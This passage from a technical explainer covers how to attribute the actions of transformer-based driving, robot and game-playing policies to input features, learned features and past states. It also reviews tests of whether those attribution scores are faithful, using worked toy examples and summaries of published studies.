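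Because the object code is 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, the object part of an obstacle's score is always three quarters of the goal's. Early versions of the policy learned to avoid obstacles and then avoided the goal as well. Bloom fixed this by training more often on the final steps of episodes. A one-hot encoding, which has a separate 0-or-1 feature for each kind of object, would give each kind its own weight.

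The codes made a clean separation harder but not impossible. A colour weight of −0.9 would have given the obstacle −0.18 and the goal 1.26. In a comment on the study, Bloom reports that a better encoding gave mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. The codes explain the particular numbers in the table better than the policy's overall behaviour.

The agent avoids obstacles when the return-to-go is 0 or 0.9 but not when it is −1. The direct route cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for every return-to-go. Information about the return-to-go can reach the state's position only through attention, so the attention heads must cause the difference.

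Bloom tested the components by replacing each one's output with its average:

- Without head 1, the agent walked into obstacles at a target of 0.9.
- Without head 0, it entered the goal from above at a target of −1, which it normally refuses to do.
- Without the feedforward network, it approached the goal from the left at the same target.

These results support the claim that the components do different jobs, although they come from a few example situations. They do not test the weights 0.27 and −0.742. A direct test would be to change only an obstacle's colour code from 2 to 5. Through the direct route, this should lower the preference for going forward by 3 × 0.742 = 2.23. Any further change would come from the heads and the feedforward network.

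The table also covers only one of 49 squares. Walls are next to other walls and the goal is always in the same corner, so the policy can recognise both from other parts of the view. Bloom found that many other squares directly affect the same preference and could not fully explain these effects.

### Finding and scoring learned features

Pixels and camera patches are not labeled with concepts like "speed" or "obstacle", so researchers look for these concepts inside the network. A learned feature is a direction in the network's activations that researchers have assigned a meaning. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a known quantity from the activations.

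A probe may find a direction that predicts the quantity well but has little effect on the action, as the two-state example shows. We can treat the current token's attention logit and value as its activation, h = (ln 3, 6). The gradient of F with respect to h is (0.75, 0.75). An obstacle adds (ln 3, 4) to h, so its score (activation times gradient) is 0.75 × ln 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.824, as before.

A probe could detect obstacles perfectly from the logit alone, because the logit is zero when the road is clear. The probe's direction would be (1, 0), with a score of only 0.75 × ln 3 = 0.824. Setting the logit to zero lowers F by 1, while removing the obstacle lowers it by 3. *Embodied Interpretability* points out that finding information with a probe does not prove that the policy uses it.

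A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions:

h = c + Σ α_i u_i + r

Here c is a fixed offset, u_i is a learned direction, α_i is how active it is, and r is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the size of r and the number or size of the active terms. Let g be the gradient of F at this layer. The score of feature i is then α_i (g · u_i), which is the first-order estimate of how much F would fall if the feature were switched off. The terms g · c and g · r again belong to no feature.

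The last of these can matter even when r is small. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, averaged the activations of the robot policy π0.5 over its 50 action tokens before fitting an autoencoder. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance, yet replacing the original activations with it cut the policy's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. For this policy, the autoencoder has to process each token separately.

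Researchers usually name a feature by looking at when it is active. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a transformer that sorts coloured shapes into four buckets by a hidden rule. For each shape and bucket, they selected features that, when active, coincided with a decision involving that shape or bucket at least 80% of the time. At least one of these features was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all of those involving a given bucket. One feature was active when the agent began an episode by trying a circle in bucket 1, which is correct under only one of the two possible rules. The features match the agent's decisions, but the researchers did not switch any off to see whether the decisions changed.

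Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They ranked features in several ways, zeroed the top features individually and let the robot policy finish its task in simulation. They subtracted only the feature's contribution from the activation, which left r in place. The table shows the average change in OpenVLA's success rate, in percentage points, from a starting rate of 68%.

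| How the features were chosen | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Activity changes at events such as a grasp | −19.2 |
| Most active near those events | −4.2 |
| Most active over the whole task | −4.5 |
| At random | +0.7 |

In OpenVLA, the most active features were therefore not the most important. In the part of π0.5 that generates actions, intervening on the top features under any of the three rankings reduced success from about 96% to between 0% and 15%. A fall that large doesn't show what a feature does, since damaging any essential part of the policy would have the same effect. Smaller changes were more informative. Strengthening one randomly chosen feature by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and it still succeeded in all 30 trials.

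A feature's effect can even be the opposite of what its name suggests. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026) named features on one set of episodes and kept only the names that held on new ones. They then fixed a feature at a high value while the policy ran. In OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 motions, this moved the arm in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% without the change.

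In π0.5, holding the feature named for movement along +x at a fixed value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Every direction that Ahmed and colleagues chose for predicting an action, including this feature's direction and those from supervised probes, pointed slightly against the gradient for that action. Activation times gradient would therefore have given the "+x" feature a negative score for moving along +x, consistent with the reduction. An analyst should use the name to describe when the feature is active and the gradient to predict its effect, then check the prediction by intervention.

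Gradients are less reliable for tracing how one learned feature affects others in a later layer. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so a small change can switch a feature on or off, and a gradient can't predict that jump. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases on small language models. Recalculating the selection after the predicted change cut the median error in the later features from 0.739 to 0.121 on one model, but made predictions of the model's output worse. To score a feature's effect on an action, the analyst can avoid this problem by differentiating F through the policy, without an autoencoder in any later layer.

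Correlation is also a problem inside the network. Grant and colleagues argue that, in robot policies trained on fixed scenes, an object and its usual location vary together in every learned feature. A feature that looks like "bowl" may therefore mean "the place where the bowl stood in training". When they copied π0.5's activations from one task into another, the robot followed the path of the first task in 99.6% of episodes, even though the scene was different. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position and replayed the activations. The arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and closed on the wrong block or on empty air. To find out what a "bowl" feature represents, an engineer can move the bowl and see whether the feature follows it or stays with the location.

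## Attributing an action to past states

An analyst can move a bowl in a scene without changing anything else, but can rarely change one moment of the past so cleanly, because successive states are nearly identical. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and records 20 frames per second moves only half a metre between frames. If a pedestrian has been visible for two seconds, she appears in 40 states, and removing one state still leaves her in the other 39.

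### Nearly identical states

Suppose the obstacle in the two-state example was already there a moment ago, so both states are (1, 1). Each token then has a value of 6 and gets half the attention, so F = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.

| Method | Previous state | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hiding the state | 0 | 0 |
| Zeroing the state | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value, zero replacement | 3 | 3 |

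Hiding one state moves its weight to the other, whose value is also 6, so F does not change. Zeroing one state leaves an empty token that takes a quarter of the attention, and F falls to 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. Zeroing both lowers F to 0, which is four times the effect of zeroing one. The Shapley value averages the two orders of adding a state:

φ = ½(4.5 − 0) + ½(6 − 4.5) = 3

As with the duplicate sensors earlier, hiding one state at a time misses a cause that both states share. Shapley values avoid this mistake, but they would also be 3 and 3 for a policy that adds 3 for each state, where hiding one state would halve F. Comparing the Shapley values with the hiding scores distinguishes the two cases.

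Attention weights are especially arbitrary here. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would also give F = 6, so two policies could divide their attention differently and still brake the same way. Wang and colleagues averaged a Decision Transformer's attention over 1,000 steps in each of two simulated tasks, hopping and running. The attention was scattered across the sequence, even though the current state in these tasks contains everything the policy needs. Attention to an old state therefore doesn't show that the policy needs it.

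### Removing blocks of time

Removing all the copies together shows how much the policy depends on what they share. Suppose the braking policy receives 20 states instead of two, all at speed 1. The first ten have a clear road and the last ten have an obstacle. The obstacle states together get three quarters of the attention, so F is again 5. The table shows the effect of hiding states from attention.

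| States hidden | Score of one state | Ten single scores added up | Score of all ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.08 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Clear road | −0.08 | −0.77 | −1 |

The block scores of 3 and −1 match the hiding scores in the original example. The single-state scores also depend on the frame rate. If the car recorded twice as many frames, each one would fall by about half, but the block scores would stay the same.

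A block that is too short leaves copies outside it, so the analyst can widen the block until its score stops changing. Hiding all ten obstacle states gives F = 2, and hiding only nine gives F = 2.92. Leaving one obstacle state visible therefore restores 0.92 of the 3 points, so the copies only partly replace each other in this policy.

Some past states contain information that no later state repeats. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of a robot that detects an object's off-centre mass while lifting it, puts the object down, and needs this information for a later grasp.

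Chen and colleagues offered early evidence that a Decision Transformer can use such an event. In their Key-to-Door task, the agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, with the whole episode as its input, the policy succeeded 94.6% of the time. They then modified the model to predict returns as well as actions, and plotted its attention weights from every time step of one successful episode. The weights peaked near the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door.

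The plot is weak evidence about what caused the actions, though it was a reasonable first step in 2021. It covers a single episode, and its lines overlap, so a reader can't tell which decisions used the key. The modified model may also have attended to the key to predict the return rather than to choose an action. More positions can attend to early events than to later ones, which is why the sepsis study corrected its scores for causal masking. A direct test would replace the steps around the key and check whether the agent still heads for the door.

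Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMemVLA*, ran tests of this kind on a robot policy that receives up to a minute of past video in most of its tasks. They kept the current observation fixed and masked either one past event or an irrelevant stretch of video. In one task, the robot has to pick up and place an object a set number of times. When they masked one completed repetition, the policy described its current step as the third repetition instead of the fourth, and the robot made one extra pick. Masking a matched segment without a pick left the count unchanged, so the masking itself did not cause the error.

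The repetitions look alike, but each one adds to the count, so similar images don't prove that a policy can do without one of them. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues set the time labels on the video frames to zero. This badly hurt performance on a task that required counting button presses but had no effect on one that required remembering where a block was.

### Information that has already moved

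A later token may already carry an earlier state's information when the policy chooses its action. Suppose a stop sign is visible in the previous state but not in the current one, and it raises F by 3. In the first layer, attention copies the sign's information to the latest position. The second layer uses only the latest position to choose the action. If nothing else affects F, zeroing one vector at a time gives these scores:

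| Where the analyst zeroes the vector | Previous position | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| At the input | 3 | 0 |
| After the first layer | 0 | 3 |

Both rows are correct. The input scores identify the state that supplied the information, and the scores after the first layer show where that information is held at that point. An analyst who reads the second row as a ranking of states would wrongly conclude that past states did not affect the action.

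Joseph Bloom's follow-up to the gridworld study, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, found this pattern in a three-layer Decision Transformer. The agent sees a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. In one case where only the starting state showed the object, changing that object from a key to a ball moved the policy from almost no preference (a logit difference of −0.066) to a strong preference for turning right (−8.275). Bloom swapped activations between the two runs and found that the information moved immediately from the starting state to the latest state token.

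In *SimpleMemVLA*, the past can affect actions only indirectly. The model writes a one-sentence description of the current subtask, and the part that generates actions receives only the tokens of this sentence and the robot's body state. When Yin and colleagues replaced the internal activations for this sentence with those for another target, the robot went to the other target. Replacing the word embeddings mostly left the robot's choice unchanged. Attribution that starts at the action generator's inputs would credit the sentence but not the video, so the analyst has to trace the scores back through the language model.

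*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scores one such route in navigation models. When a robot is told to walk past a pool table and stop in front of a television, the television may appear only in an earlier image. The method computes gradient-weighted attention between each instruction word and each image patch, which gives a separate map for each remembered image.

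The method then adjusts the current image's map, giving more weight to words that mattered in past images from a similar stage of the instruction. The resulting maps had an average similarity of 57.4% between stages, compared with 96.8% for an existing method. Lower similarity alone is not evidence of accuracy, since random maps would also differ from stage to stage.

### When a summary of the past is held fixed

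Some policies compress the past into a single vector. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, built a planner that sees only the first image of a task. A transformer processes the image and the instruction once and stores the results. A small recurrent network then updates a vector z after every action:

z_(k+1) = f(z_k, a_k)

The transformer uses the stored results and the current z to choose the next action. In one task, the agent has to pick up a printer and put it on a table. Xiao and colleagues multiplied attention by its gradient to map the image patches that influenced each action. The maps highlighted the printer before the pickup and the table afterwards, although the image was the same.

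The maps hold z and the stored results fixed, as Xiao and colleagues state. They show which parts of the image affect the next action given the current z, but not how past actions produced that z. The pickup gets no score, even though it turned the planner's attention to the table. Since nothing else in the planner's input changes during a task, all the influence of past actions has to pass through z. A simple linear model could recover the agent's displacement from the change in z in more than 99% of the states tested and, with 100% accuracy, whether the agent was carrying the printer.

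To score a past action, the analyst has to include the updates that followed it. With e_k as the embedding of action k, the chain rule gives

∂F/∂e_k = ∂F/∂z_t × ∂z_t/∂z_(t−1) × … × ∂z_(k+2)/∂z_(k+1) × ∂z_(k+1)/∂e_k

The maps treat z_t as a constant, so they include none of these terms. The same terms can be omitted by accident when a policy reuses stored calculations for past frames to save time, as *SimpleMemVLA* does. A gradient computed on such a run stops at the stored values, so the analyst has to process the whole history again to include them.

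### Histories that could not have happened

An edited past action or state can contradict what came after it. For example, if the analyst replaces the pickup with another move and keeps the later actions, the agent walks to the table and puts down a printer that it never picked up.

The two-state example shows how this affects the scores. Suppose the analyst adds an obstacle to the previous state and changes nothing else. A real obstacle would have made the car start braking earlier. If that had halved its speed by now, the current state would be (1, 0.5).

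| History | Previous state | Current state | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Previous state edited | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Previous state edited and environment re-run | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 5.5 |

The edit alone raises F by 1, which is the direct effect of the remembered obstacle when the policy's other inputs stay the same. Re-running the environment raises F by only 0.5, because the car is slower and has less need to brake. If the car had stopped, F would be 5 and the earlier obstacle would seem to have no effect.

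An engineer who wants to know whether the policy uses its memory of the previous state needs the direct effect. Re-running instead measures how hard the car would be braking now if the obstacle had appeared earlier. It requires a simulator or new trials, and many runs if the environment is random. After 50 steps, the car may be on a different street, where its score for braking has little to do with the original decision. For a treatment policy, the analyst would need a model of how the patient would have responded, and errors in that model would affect the result.

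An impossible history may also be unlike anything in training, so the policy's response to it may mean little. Yin and colleagues reduced this risk by inserting real video clips from other episodes. In one task, a clip showed a red block under a different cover, and the policy then chose that cover. A control clip, also from another episode, showed the block under the original cover and left the policy's choice unchanged. Although training included no spliced histories, the policy responded sensibly to the clips in these cases. Other policies may not, so a control clip is worth including in any test of this kind.

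### Past actions as substitutes for past states

A Decision Transformer also receives its past actions, which can reveal the states that caused them. Suppose the recorded driver brakes whenever there is an obstacle. One policy could brake when the previous state contains an obstacle, while another could brake when the previous action was braking. The two policies would behave identically on the recordings, but attribution would assign the first policy's braking to the previous state and the second's to the previous action.

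The second policy is dangerous because it can score well by copying its previous action. If a stop lasts 20 steps, copying is right on 19 of them and wrong on the first, when the car most needs to brake. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes this kind of shortcut as a major challenge in imitation learning, where a policy learns from recorded behaviour. *BPP* (2026) similarly warns that policies that see history may use features that explain the training actions but fail on the histories they encounter in use.

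Scoring the step where the action changes is more informative than averaging attribution scores over the whole stop, because the average would mostly reflect the 19 easy steps. The analyst can also edit the previous state and the previous action separately, then together. If only the action edit changes F, the policy is probably copying the previous action.

Leaving out the action tokens does not fully solve the problem, because a series of positions also reveals whether the car was braking. One remedy mentioned in *Exposing the Copycat Problem* is to hide the past positions in half the training examples, so that the policy has to learn from other cues.

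### Past returns-to-go

Past returns-to-go are redundant for a simpler reason. Given the latest one, they add only information about past rewards. Wang and colleagues tested their claim that a policy needs only the latest return-to-go by masking all the older ones in a Decision Transformer. On nine datasets of simulated movement, its normalised score changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, so the older values were of little use. Their redesigned model gained up to 31 points on the same datasets. Most of this gain probably comes from how the redesign uses the latest value, because masking the others had so little effect.

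Past rewards can still help when the states omit an important event or, as Wang and colleagues note, when states that look alike earn very different rewards.

A policy trained with all the returns-to-go may respond to the earlier ones, so the analyst should score them as a group. Changing only the latest value also creates an impossible history. If the last two values are 100 and 97, lowering the 97 to 50 implies that the agent has just earned 50 instead of 3. Lowering both by 47 keeps the reward at 3. In Bloom's memory task, the return-to-go stays constant because the reward comes only at the end. Bloom therefore changed it at every position to keep the input realistic.

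### Blurring a robot's memory

Makowski and colleagues tested how four navigation models use remembered images. In each of 12 episodes, they used three versions of the instruction and placed every model along the same correct path. At each point, they blurred a growing share of the remembered images, starting with the oldest, and measured how much the planned movement changed. They normalised the scores separately for each model because the models plan different numbers of steps ahead.

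CorrectNav and DualVLN became more sensitive as the episode went on and more of the memory was blurred, which suggests that they use information from across their history. DualVLN reacted earlier in the episode. Makowski and colleagues suggest that this is because it compresses the past into a narrow internal summary, whereas CorrectNav can still use the instruction. The sensitivity of AwareVLN and NaVILA increased less, which suggests that they depend more on recent images. AwareVLN also writes out its reasoning, which may preserve a record of its progress when the images are blurred. NaVILA was most sensitive near the start, when it may need the first images to orient itself.

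The order of blurring matters when images are nearly identical. Blurring an old view of a doorway may change nothing while a newer view remains, and the newer view then gets all the credit when it is blurred too. Makowski and colleagues note that early images are often highly correlated. Repeating the test from newest to oldest would show how much of the apparent reliance on recent images is due to the order.

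They also let the robots navigate with blurred memories, so that each error affected what the robot saw next. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

| Model | No blurring | Oldest 50% blurred | Oldest 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0 | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 48.5 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 58.2 | 49.3 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 50.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |

The rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 134 episodes, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. DualVLN's success rate rose from 42.5% to 50.7% when the blurred share increased from 30% to 40%. The losses at 90% are much too large to be due to chance.

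AwareVLN's planned movements were the least sensitive to blurring of the four models, yet it lost the most, 42.5 percentage points. CorrectNav's plans changed substantially, but it lost only 20.1 points. In the first test, the researchers put each robot back on the correct path before every decision, so a small mistake did not affect later decisions. In the second, a robot that took a wrong turn had to find its way back, and CorrectNav was apparently better at this.

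## Testing whether attribution scores are faithful

Attribution scores are faithful if they match what changes the policy's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of input changes within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in training. Gradients tend to fail the prediction condition because they describe only tiny changes. Removal methods tend to fail the training condition because the model was not trained on inputs with pieces missing. No single test covers both conditions, so an analyst needs several, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least compute.

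### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and compared the attribution scores before and after. If the scores barely change, they can't depend on what the network learned. The test has three versions, which randomise all the layers at once, randomise them one after another from the output backwards, or randomise a single layer and leave the rest as trained.

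In the two-state example, the single-layer version of the test shows that raw attention misses changes to the value formula. Suppose we keep the attention logits and replace only the value formula, 4x + 2y, with an arbitrary one, −x + 3y. The gradient for the current obstacle goes from 3.824 to −0.956, but the attention weights stay at 0.25 and 0.75. Randomising everything would have hidden this problem because the attention weights would have changed too.

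Some published attribution methods fail faithfulness tests outright. Sarpong and Commey list guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two variants of gradient saliency, as the best-known failures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that scores from a variant of relevance propagation kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original scores after the last three layers of an image classifier were randomized.

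The result depends on how the analyst measures similarity. The scores 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the same scores in reverse order, although the two rankings are opposite. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one type of map from a vision transformer kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation. The overlap between the top 10% of patches before and after was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Rank correlation and top-token overlap are therefore safer than cosine similarity for comparing a policy's scores.

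Whether an attribution method passes a sanity check also depends on the test inputs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passes the check when each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. For a driving policy, this means testing on scenes with several vehicles.

Passing proves little. If a method gave every correct score the wrong sign, its scores would still change when the weights did.

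Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the test on game-playing agents. The agents were convolutional networks rather than transformers, so the study is historical background. They randomised the layers from the output backwards and compared five removal methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. Four of the five methods depended clearly on the output layer. The exception, Noise Sensitivity, blurs small circles of the image and adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action, the method depended much more strongly on the output layer.

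*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) reports the closest later test on a transformer policy. The policies plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one customer at a time. Afifi altered the customer with the highest gradient score and counted how often the policy changed its choice, then repeated the test on a randomised copy of the policy.

| Encoder | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, random weights |
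|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47% | 27% |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% |
| Graph network with experts | 47% | 14% |

Afifi's results are not enough to conclude, as Afifi does, that part of the transformer's saliency comes from its architecture rather than from training. A faithful method should also find the inputs that drive a random network, so frequent changes in that network's choice are not evidence against the method. The random transformer also probably assigned nearly equal probabilities to its leading choices, since the alterations lowered the log-probability of its choice by only 0.01, compared with 6.18 for the trained one. A better test of the method would be to compare the attribution scores from the trained and random networks directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

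### Deleting and keeping the top-scored inputs

A deletion test removes inputs in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records the target score F after each step. If the ranking is good, F falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts with all inputs removed and restores them in the same order, so F should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

For the two-state example, we can zero the three features that are not already zero. The area is the average height of the curve.

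| Order of deletion | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, current speed, previous speed | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Obstacle, previous speed, current speed | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Previous speed, current speed, obstacle | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Average of all six orders | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 2.50 |

Attributions that rank the obstacle first correctly do better on the test. The test doesn't distinguish between ranking the current speed second and ranking the previous speed second, although the current speed has three times the gradient. It also uses only the order of the scores, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 would get the same result as 3, 2 and 1.

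Other studies test only a few fixed fractions of the tokens. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) uses two such measures for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in probability after removing the top-scoring 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and sufficiency is the average drop after keeping only those tokens. Faithful scores should give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For a policy, F is better to record than the probability, because the probability saturates.

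Counting changed actions loses even more detail. In the table, no single deletion brings F below zero, so the car still brakes whichever feature is deleted first. All the rankings would get the same count at that step.

Afifi's results show another limit of the test. Altering the customers selected by gradients, integrated gradients and a third method, DeepLIFT, changed the policy's choice at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. Yet for the transformer encoder, gradients put about 60% of the attribution on vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients put the largest share, over 40%, on delivery time windows. Afifi takes this as evidence that equally faithful methods can lead to different explanations. But the methods disagreed about the features within each customer, and the test couldn't check those attributions because it altered whole customers. Altering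 only the time windows, then only the demands, would show which method was right.

In the same results, altering the top three customers lowered the log-probability of the transformer's choice by less than altering only the top one did (4.56 against 6.37 with one of the two decoders). This happened with all six policies and is worth checking. It could come from interactions between customers or from inputs that were not in the policy's training data.

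### Why deletion tests favour deletion methods

A removal score is the result of a small deletion test. In the two-state example, the previous state scores 0.5 when removed by zeroing and −1 when removed by hiding. If the test zeroes tokens, the zeroing score predicts the result exactly and the hiding score has the wrong sign. The reverse is true if the test hides tokens.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method based on zeroing should in theory set the upper limit on such tests when they measure the change in probability. This holds only for the first token removed. Zeroing one token at a time can miss tokens that carry the same information, and a test that removes several tokens can penalise that mistake. Scores can also be built to fit the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises them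 directly for the insertion and deletion curves, so a good result on those curves is not independent evidence that the scores are faithful.

Huber and colleagues used insertion instead of deletion for this reason, but their choice of replacement introduced the same bias. They covered the whole image with either black or random noise, then uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, starting with the top-scored pixels. The table shows the area under the curve for the predicted return in Pac-Man, where higher is better.

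| Map | Test covers with black | Test covers with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | about the same as random | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same method can be far better than a random map or no better than one, depending on whether its colour suits the test. When Huber and colleagues measured how much the agent preferred its chosen action, with noise as the cover, the random map roughly tied with the best method in their main comparison in two of the four games, averaging 0.40 against 0.38 and 0.89 against 0.87. They tuned the methods' settings on the insertion test itself, trying 4,918 combinations, but found no method that did well in every version of the test.

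*Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes similar trouble with image classifiers, where the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement.

The test may also measure only how the policy reacts to strange inputs. If a policy brakes less whenever any fifth of its input is blank, every ranking of tokens produces a falling curve. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that common ways of removing pixels often fail to separate real attribution maps from random ones. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), mentions a deliberately wrong method, Fake-CAM, that beat leading methods on existing measures.

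Faithfulness tests are more reliable when they replace tokens with realistic alternatives. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that tests of language models gave consistent results across different generators of realistic replacement text, but not with other kinds of replacement. For a driving policy, an analyst could replace an obstacle state with a recorded open-road state at the same speed, or remove a whole car, as in the tests of PlanT 2.0.

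### Rebuilding the action from the scores

If scores explain an action, we should be able to work out the action from them. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Atari-style games. This is another historical result, from convolutional agents, some with a recurrent layer.

Each feature counts toward the action whose score it raises most. In Pac-Man, for example, food to the west should count toward going west. Nearby features get more weight because the agent can't reach distant ones soon. Agreement is the share of frames in which the action with the most total weight matches the action the agent took. The table shows agreement with this distance weighting.

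| Game | Occlusion | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid input | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Pac-Man, image input | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Space Invaders | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

On the Pac-Man grid, with 7,419 frames from 30 matches, the gradient methods did little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four moves. The grid's inputs are all 0 or 1, and gradients describe binary features poorly. Occlusion's advantage was much smaller in Breakout, and SmoothGrad beat occlusion in Space Invaders. With a different rule that counted only features within the best-fitting distance, plain gradients led in Space Invaders, 0.38 to 0.34.

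The test doesn't require deleting inputs, so it usefully complements deletion tests. But its result depends on the voting rule as well as the scores. If a car brakes only when an obstacle is near and the road is wet, faithful scores may still produce the wrong vote. The rule about nearby features also comes from people who know the game, and it may account for part of the result. No one appears to have repeated this test on a transformer policy.

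### Planting a known cause

The tests so far lack a correct answer to compare the scores with. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) creates one by modifying the training data, much as Bastings and colleagues did by planting words. It reports several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and rationales.

For a driving policy, an engineer could add a dashboard lamp to the recorded states, switch it on at random and relabel the actions so that the car brakes exactly when the lamp is on. No other feature then predicts braking, so a policy that brakes correctly on new recordings has to use the lamp. To test attribution scores for past states, the engineer can make braking depend on whether the lamp was on three steps earlier.

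Planting two cues at once is risky because the network may learn to use only one. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a faithful attribution map would have seemed half wrong for leaving out the central objects. The paper's solution is to design the network as well as the data.

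The two-state example is a designed network of this kind. If we change its value formula to 4x, speed has no effect on F, so a faithful score for speed must be zero. Gradients, integrated gradients and zeroing all give zero. Conditional Shapley values can give a nonzero score, because a low speed may still indicate an obstacle.

Some tasks provide a presumed cause for an action, so the policy doesn't need retraining to plant one. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a Connect Four agent that finds a winning move in 99% of cases. It treated the three pieces that the move completes into a line as the correct answer, and counted how often the three top-scored pieces were among them. This test is weaker than one with a planted cue, because the agent may have recognised the position in some other way.

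A test with a planted cause also needs a control that ignores the behaviour being explained. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in a language model and tried to trace it to the training data, which is a different kind of attribution. Ranking the training steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance, and matched or beat the best method targeted at the behaviour on two of three seeds. A similar control for state tokens would rank them by recency or by the length of their vectors.

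The main weakness of planting a cue is that it tests the attribution method on a different policy from the one that needs explaining. A lamp is also a simple cue in a known place, so a method that finds it may still miss a cause spread over many features. But a method that misses the lamp is unlikely to do better on harder cases.

### Changing the environment

An analyst can also test the claims people draw from the scores. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that used saliency maps as evidence, only three of which were accompanied by a further experiment. The paper proposes stating such claims in a standard form that an experiment can refute: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

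The study tested three claims in ToyBox, a version of Atari games where the experimenter can set the game's state. The agents were convolutional networks, so the results are of historical interest, but the experimental designs can be used on other policies.

- **Aiming at tunnels.** In Breakout, a gap in the bricks was salient, which suggested that the agent aims at such gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the gap became more salient on one side of the screen and less on the other. The pattern did not return when they moved the ball and paddle too.
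- **Using the score.** In Amidar, the displayed score was salient. They altered it in four ways, such as fixing it or changing it at random, and ran 50 samples of each. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the two changes was 0.041 to 0.274, and significant for only one alteration.
- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when close. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak and differed in sign. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant.

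These results count more against the claims than against the maps. The Breakout agent may have used the gap on only one side, in which case the map was accurate for that frame and the general claim was wrong. In Amidar, altering the score hurt the agent's performance, so the map correctly showed that the score mattered but could not show how.

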